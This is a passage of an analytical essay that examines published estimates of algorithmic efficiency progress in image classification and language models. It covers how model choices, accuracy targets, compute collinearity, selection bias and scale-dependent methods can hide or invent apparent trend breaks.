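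Erdil and Besiroglu use Shapley values to divide the credit for improvement between compute, data and algorithms. An input's Shapley value is the gain from updating it, averaged over every possible order of updating the inputs. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, algorithms get 65% of the credit and compute 35%. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger and later network, algorithms get 42%, compute 44% and data 15%. Epoch AI's rough summary is 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data.

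Algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 30% from ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e. The share fell because the later networks used so much more compute and data. The drop can't be evidence that algorithmic progress slowed, since the model uses the same yearly trend for both periods.

### Why the rate is constant

In both equations, the only term for the year is a single coefficient multiplied by the time since 2012, so the fitted rate of improvement is the same every year, whatever the data look like. If efficiency grew by half a doubling per year from 2012 to 2016 and by one and a half doublings per year from 2016 to 2020, a single trend fitted to evenly spaced measurements would give one doubling per year, which is wrong for every year. With more models in the later years, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's data, the estimate would shift towards the later rate.

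Erdil and Besiroglu explain in an appendix that they would have preferred to estimate a separate level of efficiency for every year, if they had had enough models for each. They had too few, most of them from later years, so the yearly estimates would have been very noisy. They assumed a constant rate instead, accepting a possible bias in exchange for less noise, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant. They write that their data are "simply not sufficiently high quality" to answer questions about changes in the trend.

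I think people sometimes miss this when they quote the nine-month figure.

 The figure is an average over the period, and it fits a steady pace or an uneven one equally well.

### How the target changes the rate

Erdil and Besiroglu's main criticism of the older method is that its result depends on the accuracy target. They illustrate this by using their own model to calculate the halving time of the compute needed for various targets.

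| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time | Halvings per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 1.6 |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 1.6 |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 1.8 |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 2.2 |
| 88% | 0.67 months | 17.9 |

The halving time varies more than elevenfold, although the underlying yearly trends never change. The likely reason is the ceiling that the data term puts on accuracy. Near the ceiling, a network needs enormous amounts of compute for a small gain, so even a slight rise in the ceiling saves a great deal of compute. Writing s for the ceiling σ(D), the model implies that the logarithm of the compute needed to reach accuracy P falls each year by

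[a₁ + b₁ × (1 − s) / (1 − P/s)] / a₂.

As P approaches s, the second term in the brackets grows without limit. With AlexNet's dataset and the estimates above, s is about 0.86 in 2012. The formula then gives halving times of 7.6 months at 60%, 6.4 months at 80% and 4.2 months at 84%, which is roughly the pattern in the table. No amount of compute would have reached 88% in 2012 with that dataset.

This could easily produce a false trend break. An analyst might measure progress at 60% accuracy until 2016 and then switch to 84%. The switch would look reasonable, since researchers do move to harder targets as the old ones become easy. But the measured rate would rise from 1.6 halvings per year to 2.2, a speed-up of more than 40%, with no change in the pace of research. If a major framework came out around the same time, the speed-up would be attributed to it.

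The threshold explains less of the gap between the two published estimates than Erdil and Besiroglu suggest. At a threshold of 60%, slightly below AlexNet's level, their model gives 7.7 months, less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. In their table, the threshold makes little difference until it passes about 80%. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as the choice of models or sampling error, which is possible given the wide interval.

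Hernandez and Brown had worried about the same problem and checked a harder target, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50. They found a tenfold gain and a doubling time of 17 months, and were surprised that it was so close to 16. Their figures for running trained networks weaken this check. The paper reports a tenfold gain in that efficiency from ResNet-50 to EfficientNet in three and a half years, a doubling time of 13 months. A tenfold gain in training efficiency over the same period should also give about 13 months. The harder target would then show faster progress, as Erdil and Besiroglu would expect.

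### Where the series begin and end

OpenAI meant to continue the record-holder series through *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list to which anyone could propose new records. The list last changed in June 2020, and its latest image entry is EfficientNet from May 2019, so the series does not cover DeepSpeed, FlashAttention, PyTorch 2.0 or AI coding assistants. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 paper can cover at most the first year or so of coding assistants.

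There appears to be no new estimate for image classification from 2025 or 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still gives the 44-fold fall and the 16-month doubling time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) averages Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month figure for vision with three other estimates of efficiency progress. Recent work, such as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), has concentrated on language models. The ten most recent items on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, dated August 2025 to September 2026, include no new vision estimate.

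New models could extend the series forwards, but the missing early years are harder to fill. Both series begin with AlexNet in June 2012, more than five years after NVIDIA unveiled CUDA and at least two years after Theano appeared. With no measurements from before those releases, neither series can show whether they changed the rate of progress. The record-holder series has only one point from before cuDNN, AlexNet, which is not enough to estimate an earlier rate.

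Retraining older networks with modern techniques might help show when the rate of algorithmic progress changed. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques one by one to an image network from 1989, cutting its error rate by more than half without using more compute or data. This shows that large algorithmic gains were possible between 1989 and 2022, but it compares only the two ends of the period. To date a change around 2007 or 2010, someone would have to repeat the experiment with networks from the years in between, on a task that all of them could learn.

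## The direct test for a break in language models

Researchers have published more usable results for language models than for image classifiers, and Ho and colleagues had enough of them to test directly for a change in the rate of algorithmic progress. They estimated much faster progress after the start of 2017 than before it. The difference was small at the four other dates they tried, and they did not conclude that progress had sped up. Whether their caution was justified depends on how their model turns test scores into a rate, and on how few of the scores date from before 2017.

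### A scaling law with the date added

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its loss, L, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Papers usually report perplexity, which is e^L. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

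Ho and colleagues start from a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A / N^α is the error due to the model's limited size, B / D^β is the error due to limited data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. They then assume that better algorithms work like a bigger model and a bigger dataset, and that both of these effective quantities grow exponentially over time. With Y for the publication date and Y₀ for a reference year, the model becomes

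L = A × N^(−α_param) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + B × D^(−β_data) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀)).

E has dropped out because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Putting it back barely changed the doubling time. These are the estimates from the first version of the paper, which Ho and colleagues posted in March 2024:

| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α_param | Effect of more parameters | 0.068 | 0.045 to 0.127 |
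| α_year | Yearly trend, parameter term | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| β_data | Effect of more data | 0.040 | 0.023 to 0.062 |
| β_year | Yearly trend, data term | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |

Effective parameters grow at a rate of α_year / α_param per year, and effective data at β_year / β_data. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two growth rates add up, and effective compute doubles every

ln(2) / (α_year / α_param + β_year / β_data) years.

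With the numbers in the table, the rates are 0.06 and 0.90, which sum to 0.96. Dividing ln(2) by 0.96 gives 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report 8.4 months, the median from 100 random resamples of the data.

In this fit nearly all the progress comes through the data term, but that split is unreliable, because the intervals for both yearly coefficients include zero. The two are negatively correlated. A resample that gives a high value for one tends to give a low value for the other, so the data tell us more about their combined effect than about either alone. (Compute and the date also rose together over the period, which makes their effects hard to separate in any model of this kind.)

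### The data and the two published intervals

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers, and evaluated 25 models themselves. The perplexities come from three standard tests: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which use Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. About 231 models, from 2012 to 2023, had a known perplexity, publication date, parameter count and dataset size. Ho and colleagues then kept at most three models from any one paper, so that a few papers with long tables of results wouldn't dominate.

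They chose their model from about 90 specifications by cross-validation, repeatedly leaving out one data point and checking how well the fit predicted it. Their preferred specification has separate values of A and B for each of the three tests but a single rate of progress, and it explains about 91% of the variation in held-out results.

The abstract of the first version gives a doubling time of about 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In the version for the NeurIPS conference later that year, the estimate is still about 8 months, but the interval is 2 to 22 months, even though it is only a 90% interval. The change looks drastic partly because the first interval comes from the preferred model alone and the second from many models combined.

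| | First version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model, median | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |
| Preferred model, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| Combined models, median | 7.8 months | 7.5 months |
| Combined models, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |

An appendix to the NeurIPS version gives two reasons why the like-for-like intervals also changed. Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the dataset after reviewing it again, and they changed how they combined models. They had previously pooled the ten best-scoring pairs of a model structure and a regularisation strength (a setting that pulls coefficients towards zero), so one structure could appear several times with slightly different settings. On the scores in the NeurIPS version, the ten best pairs would come from only four structures. The new method takes one fit from each of 13 structures, which captures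 more of the disagreement between them, so the wider combined interval probably reflects the uncertainty better.

A new way of combining models can't have changed the preferred model's estimate, though, and its median doubling time fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months. That is a rise from 1.4 to 2.0 doublings per year, or 38%. Ho and colleagues say the effect of the corrections was well within their earlier uncertainty, which is true. But a 38% rise between two periods would count as a substantial trend break, and here a rise of that size came from reanalysing the same dataset. The estimated pace of improvement in loss hardly changed, with β_year going from 0.036 to 0.038. The larger change was in β_data, which fell from 0.040 to 0.030. If extra data helps less, the same yearly improvement is equivalent to a larger increase in data, so the doubling time gets shorter.

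The estimated doubling time also depends on how D is defined. Ho and colleagues use dataset size, although some papers in their collection report between 100 and 1,000 passes through the dataset. If D counts each token once, 6ND understates the arithmetic for a model trained with 100 passes by a factor of 100. When they counted every token processed during training, including repeats, the median doubling time fell to 3.0 months in the NeurIPS version, or 1.7 months if they assumed a single pass for papers that didn't report the number. The interval for the 1.7-month estimate included negative values. They prefer dataset size because repeated passes have diminishing returns. When they adjusted for this, again assuming one pass where the number was missing, the median was 5.8 months, close to their main result.

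People who quote the paper rarely mention any of this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls it the canonical paper on algorithmic progress and summarises its result as a threefold fall in required compute per year. The summary by Ho and colleagues on Epoch AI's website still gives the narrower interval of 5 to 14 months.

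### Moving the cutoff

The model assumes a constant rate, and Ho and colleagues say its structure doesn't suit a search for fine-grained speed-ups or slowdowns. But they did test for a single change of rate by adding a dummy variable, which is 0 for models from before the start of a chosen year and 1 for later models. This lets the fit give the earlier and later models different doubling times. In the worked example above, adding 0.018 to β_year after the cutoff would shorten the doubling time from 8.7 months to 5.9.

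Ho and colleagues ran the test with cutoffs at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. They show the resulting doubling times only in a chart, without printed values, on an axis from 0 to 3, apparently in years. The median doubling time is shorter after every cutoff, but usually only marginally. The exception is 2017, where they call the difference "very pronounced".

They conclude that this is not strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. They don't rule out weaker effects, because their approach is "statistically under-powered", meaning it would often miss a real change of moderate size.

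MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where some of the researchers worked, said they found "no evidence of a speedup or slowdown". That goes further than the paper, which reports a pronounced difference at one date and small differences in the same direction at the rest. In the same account, Tamay Besiroglu, one of the paper's lead authors, says his team's preferred explanation is that algorithmic progress has stayed roughly constant while compute grew much faster.

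He was explaining why algorithms' share of the credit for better models has fallen. Ho and colleagues attribute about 44% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 one to algorithms, but only about 7% of the improvement between a 2018 model and GPT-3. As with the image networks, this fall alone can't show that algorithmic progress slowed. Ho and colleagues argue against a slowdown by pointing out that the estimated rate of progress rises slightly after the 2018 cutoff. This is weak support, because the test could easily miss a moderate speed-up and so could also miss a moderate slowdown.

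A cruder check in the paper suggests that progress has slowed in recent years. The compute needed to roughly match the loss of Megatron-LM, a large language model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, a later model, it halved every 16.6 months. Both are slower than the 6.1-month median for the whole period. But the first version of the paper gave 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's level and 5.9 for GPT-2's, so the choice of target could easily account for the gap. Ho and colleagues don't rely on this method.

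### One cutoff out of five

If progress had permanently sped up at the start of 2017, the neighbouring cutoffs should show it too. Moving the cutoff from 2017 to 2018 only shifts the 2017 models from "after" to "before".

A made-up example shows roughly how much the difference should shrink. Suppose efficiency grows by 0.5 doublings a year until the start of 2017 and by 1.5 a year afterwards, and is measured without error in the middle of each year from 2012 to 2023. For each cutoff, an analyst fits one straight line to the measurements before it and another to those after it.

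| Cutoff (start of year) | Doublings per year before | Doublings per year after | Difference | Ho and colleagues' result on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 0.96 | Not pronounced |
| 2017 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | Very pronounced |
| 2018 | 0.57 | 1.50 | 0.93 | Slightly faster after |
| 2019 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.80 | Not pronounced |
| 2020 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 0.68 | Not pronounced |

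In the invented series, an analyst who places the cutoff one year too early or too late still finds more than 90% of the true change. In the real data, the difference is marginal when the cutoff is one year either side of 2017. The exact figures for the invented series depend on how the analyst joins the two lines, and real data are far noisier, but a lasting break that is obvious with a 2017 cutoff shouldn't nearly disappear with a 2018 one. This pattern makes more sense if the 2017 result depends on a few models from 2016 and 2017 and which side of the cutoff they fall on.

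Testing five dates also raises the chance of finding a break by luck. If there were no break and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, five independent tests would have a 23% chance of producing at least one. These five tests share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, though still above 5%. The result for the start of 2017 would be stronger evidence if someone had predicted that date beforehand instead of finding it by testing several years.

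The cutoffs all fall on the first of January and were chosen without reference to tooling releases or any other event. The start of 2017 is close to PyTorch's public launch, but much else changed in the field around then. The range of dates also leaves out most of the candidate releases. cuDNN came out in 2014, more than a year before the earliest cutoff, and FlashAttention and PyTorch 2.0 came out after the latest one. Because the cutoff sorts models by publication date, many models published just after it would have come from code that researchers wrote before it.

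### The thin record before 2017

Ho and colleagues list the shortage of data from before 2017 among the limitations of their paper. This directly affects the 2017 result, because one of the two doubling times being compared comes entirely from those earlier models. A few of them with unusually good or bad perplexities could change that estimate a great deal. The later doubling time is based on far more models, but the comparison between the two is still at least as uncertain as the earlier estimate.

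Expressing the difference as doubling times in months makes it look larger. Suppose the true rate was 0.6 doublings per year before 2017 and 1.6 afterwards, and that each estimate could be off by 0.2 either way. The later doubling time would be between 6.7 and 8.6 months, but the earlier one could be from 15 to 30 months. If chance pushed the earlier rate down, a chart of doubling times would show a very tall bar for the years before 2017.

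The early data are too sparse to support either answer. Progress may have been slower before 2017, and a small sample could hide a break, as it might have at the 2016 cutoff, where even fewer models fall on the early side. But the only striking difference comes from a comparison that depends heavily on a few data points, so it deserves less weight than its size suggests.

Changes in how researchers measured perplexity could also have contributed. Around 2018, when OpenAI released its first GPT model, language models began to use pieces of words as tokens instead of whole words. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which this switch reduced the perplexity of an otherwise unchanged older network by about 30%. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress reduces perplexity by about 10%, so the switch had a larger effect than three years of progress. They expect it to appear in their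 data as a one-time change that may exaggerate the improvement from GPT onwards.

They argue that such inconsistencies don't much affect their average rate. When they added a term for vocabulary size, the doubling time only fell from 6.1 months to 5.5. This supports their claim about the average, but a test for a break is more sensitive to one-time changes. Their description of the test mentions a change in the growth rate but no separate jump in level. If the test gives later models a different yearly coefficient, counted from the same reference year, a level shift near the cutoff can look like a trend break.

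### What the transformer contributed

The transformer, introduced in 2017, could have produced such a level shift. Before it, most language models were recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's effect with another variant of their model that multiplies every transformer's loss by a constant between 0 and 1. The data contain 103 transformers and 127 other models.

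In the first version of the paper, the transformer reduces loss by 4.6%. In the fitted model, loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so it takes a lot of extra compute to get the same reduction. The median compute-equivalent gain is 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The NeurIPS version gives 9.6, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. These figures apply to a training run of 10^25 FLOP. For a run of 10^22 FLOP, the first version gives 6.6, so the estimate doesn't depend much on scale within this model.

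A 7.2-fold gain is about 2.8 doublings, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. On a logarithmic scale, it is about a fifth of the total gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolate for 2014 to 2023. If researchers adopted the transformer gradually between 2017 and 2023, it would have added about 0.4 doublings per year to an average of 1.4. The break test has no term for architecture, so this would have appeared as faster progress after 2017, even if everything else had continued at the same pace.

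However, the transformer doesn't explain the timing especially well. The earliest decoder-only transformer in the data (the type GPT belongs to) dates from 2018. If the transformer were the main reason for the difference at the start of 2017, the difference at the start of 2018 should be at least as large, because that cutoff would separate recurrent networks from these transformers more cleanly. Ho and colleagues found only a slight difference at the 2018 cutoff.

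One check is to remove the transformers and see whether progress among the remaining models also sped up in 2017. Ho and colleagues estimated progress for the non-transformers alone, but assumed a constant rate. Their central estimate was a doubling time of 8.8 months, close to the figure for all models, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that efficiency fell, so these data couldn't rule out that the older architectures made no algorithmic progress. In the NeurIPS version, they give a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months and call the estimates extremely noisy. The 127 models were too few to establish one rate, so they were also too few to estimate separate rates before and after 2017 reliably.

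## Why separating compute from algorithms can hide or invent a break

Training compute has grown over time. A language model from 2022 is usually much bigger than one from 2016, so a regression with one term for scale and another for date can barely separate their effects. Statisticians call this collinearity. Ho and colleagues list it as a limitation of their work, because researchers have tended to introduce better algorithms and bigger training runs at the same time.

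A simplified case shows how little an analyst may learn from such data. Suppose the reducible loss (the part that more compute can remove) is proportional to compute to the power −p. Compute doubles k times a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles g times, so effective compute doubles k + g times. The base-2 logarithm of the reducible loss then falls by p × (k + g) each year. If every laboratory followed exactly the same compute trend, an analyst could measure this fall and k but could not determine p and g separately. In the table, compute doubles twice a year, about the rate that Ho and colleagues cite, and the logarithm of the reducible loss falls by 0.15 a year.

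| Scaling exponent p | Doublings of effective compute per year | Left over for algorithms (g) | Algorithmic doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 3.75 | 1.75 | 7 months |
| 0.050 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 12 months |
| 0.060 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 24 months |
| 0.075 | 2.00 | 0 | No progress |

All four rows fit the data perfectly. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends entirely on the exponent, and small changes in the exponent change the estimate a lot.

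A wrong exponent can also create a false trend break. If the true exponent is p and the analyst uses p̂, then

measured rate = (p / p̂) × (k + g) − k.

Suppose the true exponent is 0.06 but the analyst uses 0.05, and algorithms improve by 0.5 doublings a year. When compute doubles twice a year, the measured rate of algorithmic progress is 1.0 doublings a year. If compute growth rises to three doublings a year, the measured rate rises to 1.2, although algorithms are improving no faster. If the analyst used 0.07 instead, the same rise in compute growth would lower the measured rate from 0.14 to zero, which could hide a real acceleration.

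Ho and colleagues describe a sharp increase in compute growth around 2018 and 2019, followed by a return to the earlier rate. These years are in the middle of the range of dates at which they tested for a break.

### Laboratories choose their compute

Real laboratories don't all follow one compute trend. Some models in any given year are much bigger than others, and a regression can estimate the exponent only by comparing them. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this comparison is biased, because a laboratory decides how much compute to use after seeing how good its algorithms are, for example in small trial runs. In Ho and colleagues' equation, by contrast, all laboratories have equally good algorithms on any given date.

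Whitfill works through a version in which dataset size, D, is the only input:

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − β × ε

Here L is the loss, Y is the date, and ε is how much better a laboratory's algorithms are than the trend for that date. Nobody observes ε, so the regression leaves it out. The true rate of progress, g, is β_year / β. In a large sample, the error in the estimated rate is

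error = −(g + k) × S / (V + S).

In this formula, k is the yearly growth rate of dataset size, S is the covariance between ln D and ε, and V is the variance in ln D that remains after removing its time trend. When laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, S is positive. The regression then attributes some gains from algorithms to data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. When S is negative, the estimate is too high, provided that V + S stays positive. Collinearity makes both errors larger, because the more closely dataset size tracks time, the smaller V is and the larger the error from a given S.

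It isn't obvious whether S is positive or negative. Whitfill points out that the companies with the biggest datasets may also have the best algorithms, since both require good engineering. But a company with much better algorithms might release the leading model after training it on a modest dataset, and see no reason to use more data.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill used the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data to simulate losses with a true rate of 45% a year. He ran 1,000 simulations for each correlation between ln D and ε.

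| Correlation | Estimated yearly rate | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 16.5% | 0.24 | 50 months |
| 0 | 45% (correct) | 0.65 | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 93% | 1.34 | 9 months |

(The last two columns treat the percentages as continuous growth rates, as the simulation does.) Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ. Still, the two estimates differ more than fivefold, even though the true rate is the same in both.

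Whitfill also offers a rough estimate for the real data. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. If selection explains the gap, Ho and colleagues overstate algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this a first pass and says the two estimates could differ for many other reasons.

The factor of nine is probably far too large. In Whitfill's equations, the estimated β_year exceeds the true one by k times the shortfall in β. Ho and colleagues' estimate of β_year is only 0.036, so if selection caused the whole shortfall of 0.33, the true β_year would be negative whenever datasets grew by more than about 11% a year. Datasets grew much faster than that, which would mean algorithms got worse. Much of the gap more likely arises because Ho and colleagues leave out irreducible loss. Their β therefore describes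 proportional falls in total loss, which are smaller than those in reducible loss. This shrinks β and β_year by roughly the same proportion, so the effect mostly cancels out of the rate.

Whitfill doesn't discuss tooling releases, but the formula implies that a release could change the estimated rate without changing the true rate. Suppose only laboratories with excellent engineers can train on large datasets at first, and they also have the best algorithms. If the correlation is +0.5, an analyst using the simulated numbers would measure 16.5% a year. If a framework then makes large-scale training easy for everyone and the correlation falls to zero, the measured rate nearly triples to 45%. A tool that only the best laboratories could use well would raise the correlation and could hide a real speed-up. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody appears to have measured the correlation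 before and after a release.

The false break in this example arises when the analyst fits the two periods separately. A test that uses one exponent for both periods avoids it, but is still vulnerable to changes in the growth of compute, as in the earlier example.

Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding an outside event that changed compute without changing the quality of algorithms. A tooling release would be a poor choice of event because it could easily change both.

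### Methods that gain more from more compute

Newer methods can have a different exponent from older ones, so even an unbiased estimate of the exponent may not be enough. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolate for language models. They began with ablations, swapping one component of a model for an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed.

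Most of the gains were small. On a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by 1.44. Learning rate schedules differed by less than 5%. Rearranging how the network rescales its internal signals gave a larger gain, a factor of 1.87. With all the changes combined, a modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the leading type of recurrent network before transformers. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have given a factor of 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components suit the models of their own time, so an old component performs worse in a new model than it did in an old one.

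Neither figure is close to 22,000. But these measurements came from runs of around 10^15 FLOP, and the gain depended on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained models of various sizes, the LSTM's reducible loss scaled as compute to the power −0.067. The exponent was −0.089 for a 2017-style transformer and −0.093 for a modern one, so most of the change came from replacing the LSTM rather than from later refinements to the transformer.

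The consequence follows from a little algebra. Let the old method's reducible loss be a × C^(−p) and the new method's b × C^(−q). To match a new model trained with compute C, the old method needs an amount C_old such that

a × C_old^(−p) = b × C^(−q).

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = (a / b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1).

If p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain grows whenever compute grows. For the LSTM and the modern transformer, q/p − 1 is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.4. (Here C is the compute of the new models, which is what a historical series records. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain by the old method's compute, for which the exponent is 1 − p/q.)

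Now suppose that everyone already uses the modern transformer, nobody improves it, and laboratories only train bigger models. An analyst who measures progress against the LSTM would find:

| Growth in compute per year | Measured algorithmic growth per year | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | — |
| 2× | 1.31× | 0.39 | 31 months |
| 4.2× | 1.75× | 0.80 | 15 months |
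| 8× | 2.24× | 1.16 | 10 months |
| 10× | 2.44× | 1.29 | 9 months |

Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.2× a year for the largest training runs. In their text, they put the resulting growth relative to LSTMs at about 63% a year, though their published exponents imply 75%. At either rate, there would appear to be substantial "algorithmic progress" even if research had stopped.

The calculation matches the earlier formula for a wrong exponent, with g set to zero and the LSTM's exponent used for transformers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models competition between developers with different amounts of compute, treats such a change of exponent as equivalent to multiplying one of its growth rates by a constant.

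A hardware release could therefore change the measured trend in algorithmic progress even if no algorithm improved. Suppose a new chip lets laboratories increase compute by 8× a year instead of 4.2×. The measured rate of algorithmic progress rises 45%, from 0.80 to 1.16 doublings a year, and stays there as long as compute grows at the new pace. If the chip instead allows a single fourfold increase in compute, after which the old growth resumes, the measured gain jumps once by a factor of 1.7, which is a level shift. Counting FLOP correctly doesn't remove the error, because it comes from assuming that a given increase in compute is worth the same under both methods.

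*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme case. Analysts usually treat capability as algorithmic quality times training compute, and calculate quality by dividing capability by compute. Suppose instead that capability equals compute times the smaller of algorithmic quality and compute. Once algorithmic quality exceeds compute, capability is compute squared. Dividing by compute then gives compute, so measured algorithmic quality doubles every time compute does.

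### Progress relative to what?

Measured progress also depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency appears to grow exponentially when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues assume need twice the compute at every scale. A hardware release that sped up the scaling of these models would therefore cause a trend break only in the comparison with LSTMs.

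If the transformer offered a constant saving, its adoption would produce a level shift. With a steeper exponent, it produces a trend break, because the saving grows for as long as compute does. With compute growing 4.2× a year, this one invention adds about 0.8 doublings a year relative to LSTMs. That would fit the faster progress Ho and colleagues found after 2017, but it makes the small differences they found at later cutoffs harder to explain. Their finding that the transformer's advantage barely depends on scale is weak evidence against this, because they gave transformers and older networks the same exponents.

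Gundlach and colleagues found a second scale-dependent change in how laboratories divide compute between model size and data. An influential 2020 rule, named after its lead author Jared Kaplan, put most of any increase in compute into bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that model size and data should grow about equally. The older rule works well at moderate scale but gets worse in very large runs. Gundlach and colleagues' formula puts the compute saving from the newer rule at about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP and 7× at 10^23.

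In the latest version of their paper, they reconstruct a total gain of 3,360× at the scale of 2023 training runs. Moving from LSTMs to early transformers contributes 352×, and the Chinchilla rule contributes 3.7×. Together these make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. (The first version gave a total of 6,930×, which commentators still quote.)

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from the first version to compare progress with and without growth in compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the path of the largest training runs, but only every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Forethought also cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with scale, reaching 7× at 10^22 FLOP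 in one and 20× at 10^20 FLOP in the other. If those studies are right, the constant factor of 2 is too low, and compute explains even more of the measured progress.

Research might still have achieved a lot if compute had not grown. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because compute was growing. With fixed compute, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

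### How much the experiments can support

The reconstruction relies on scaling experiments with very small models, including transformers with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. In a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI about the first version of the paper, Anson Ho, joint first author of the language-model estimate, finds scale-dependence plausible. But he objects that the experiments stop at about 10^18 FLOP, or under 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. The exponents might change over that range.

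Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated total gain over such a wide range of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The yearly rate changes less. If the LSTM's exponent stays at 0.067, the same variation gives a doubling time from scaling alone of 12 to 20 months, compared with 15 in the table. So the size of the historical gain is very uncertain, but the false growth is substantial throughout this range.

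A better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap further. Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and they say that better settings might change the exponent. The other evidence they cite is mixed. Transformers scaled better than LSTMs in one study of speech models, but in another study, translation models with and without LSTM components benefited about equally from more data.

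The historical data don't resolve this question either. Ho and colleagues tried models in which the exponents change over time. These models explained between 88% and 91% of the variation in held-out results, about as much as their preferred model. Later work often keeps the simpler assumption of fixed exponents. For its main estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, assumes that better algorithms shift the line relating capability to compute without changing its slope.

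### Better data as a rival explanation

Ho and colleagues' model can't show whether a gain came from an algorithm that learns more from the same text or from better text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that better text accounts for most of the recent gains. He writes that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, although their architectures and training methods are practically identical. He attributes almost all of the difference to more data, and above all to data closer to the tasks that benchmarks test. He says he is relying on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence, and he proposed testing the claim by training old and new architectures on old and new datasets.

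In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran much the same experiment. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Newer datasets reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

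When Patel and Han upgraded both at once, efficiency grew by 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, but the gains don't simply multiply, as Gundlach and colleagues also found in their ablations. At the combined rate, efficiency doubles about every 18 months, much slower than Ho and colleagues' doubling time of eight months. Patel and Han think this is partly because some methods only help at larger scales.

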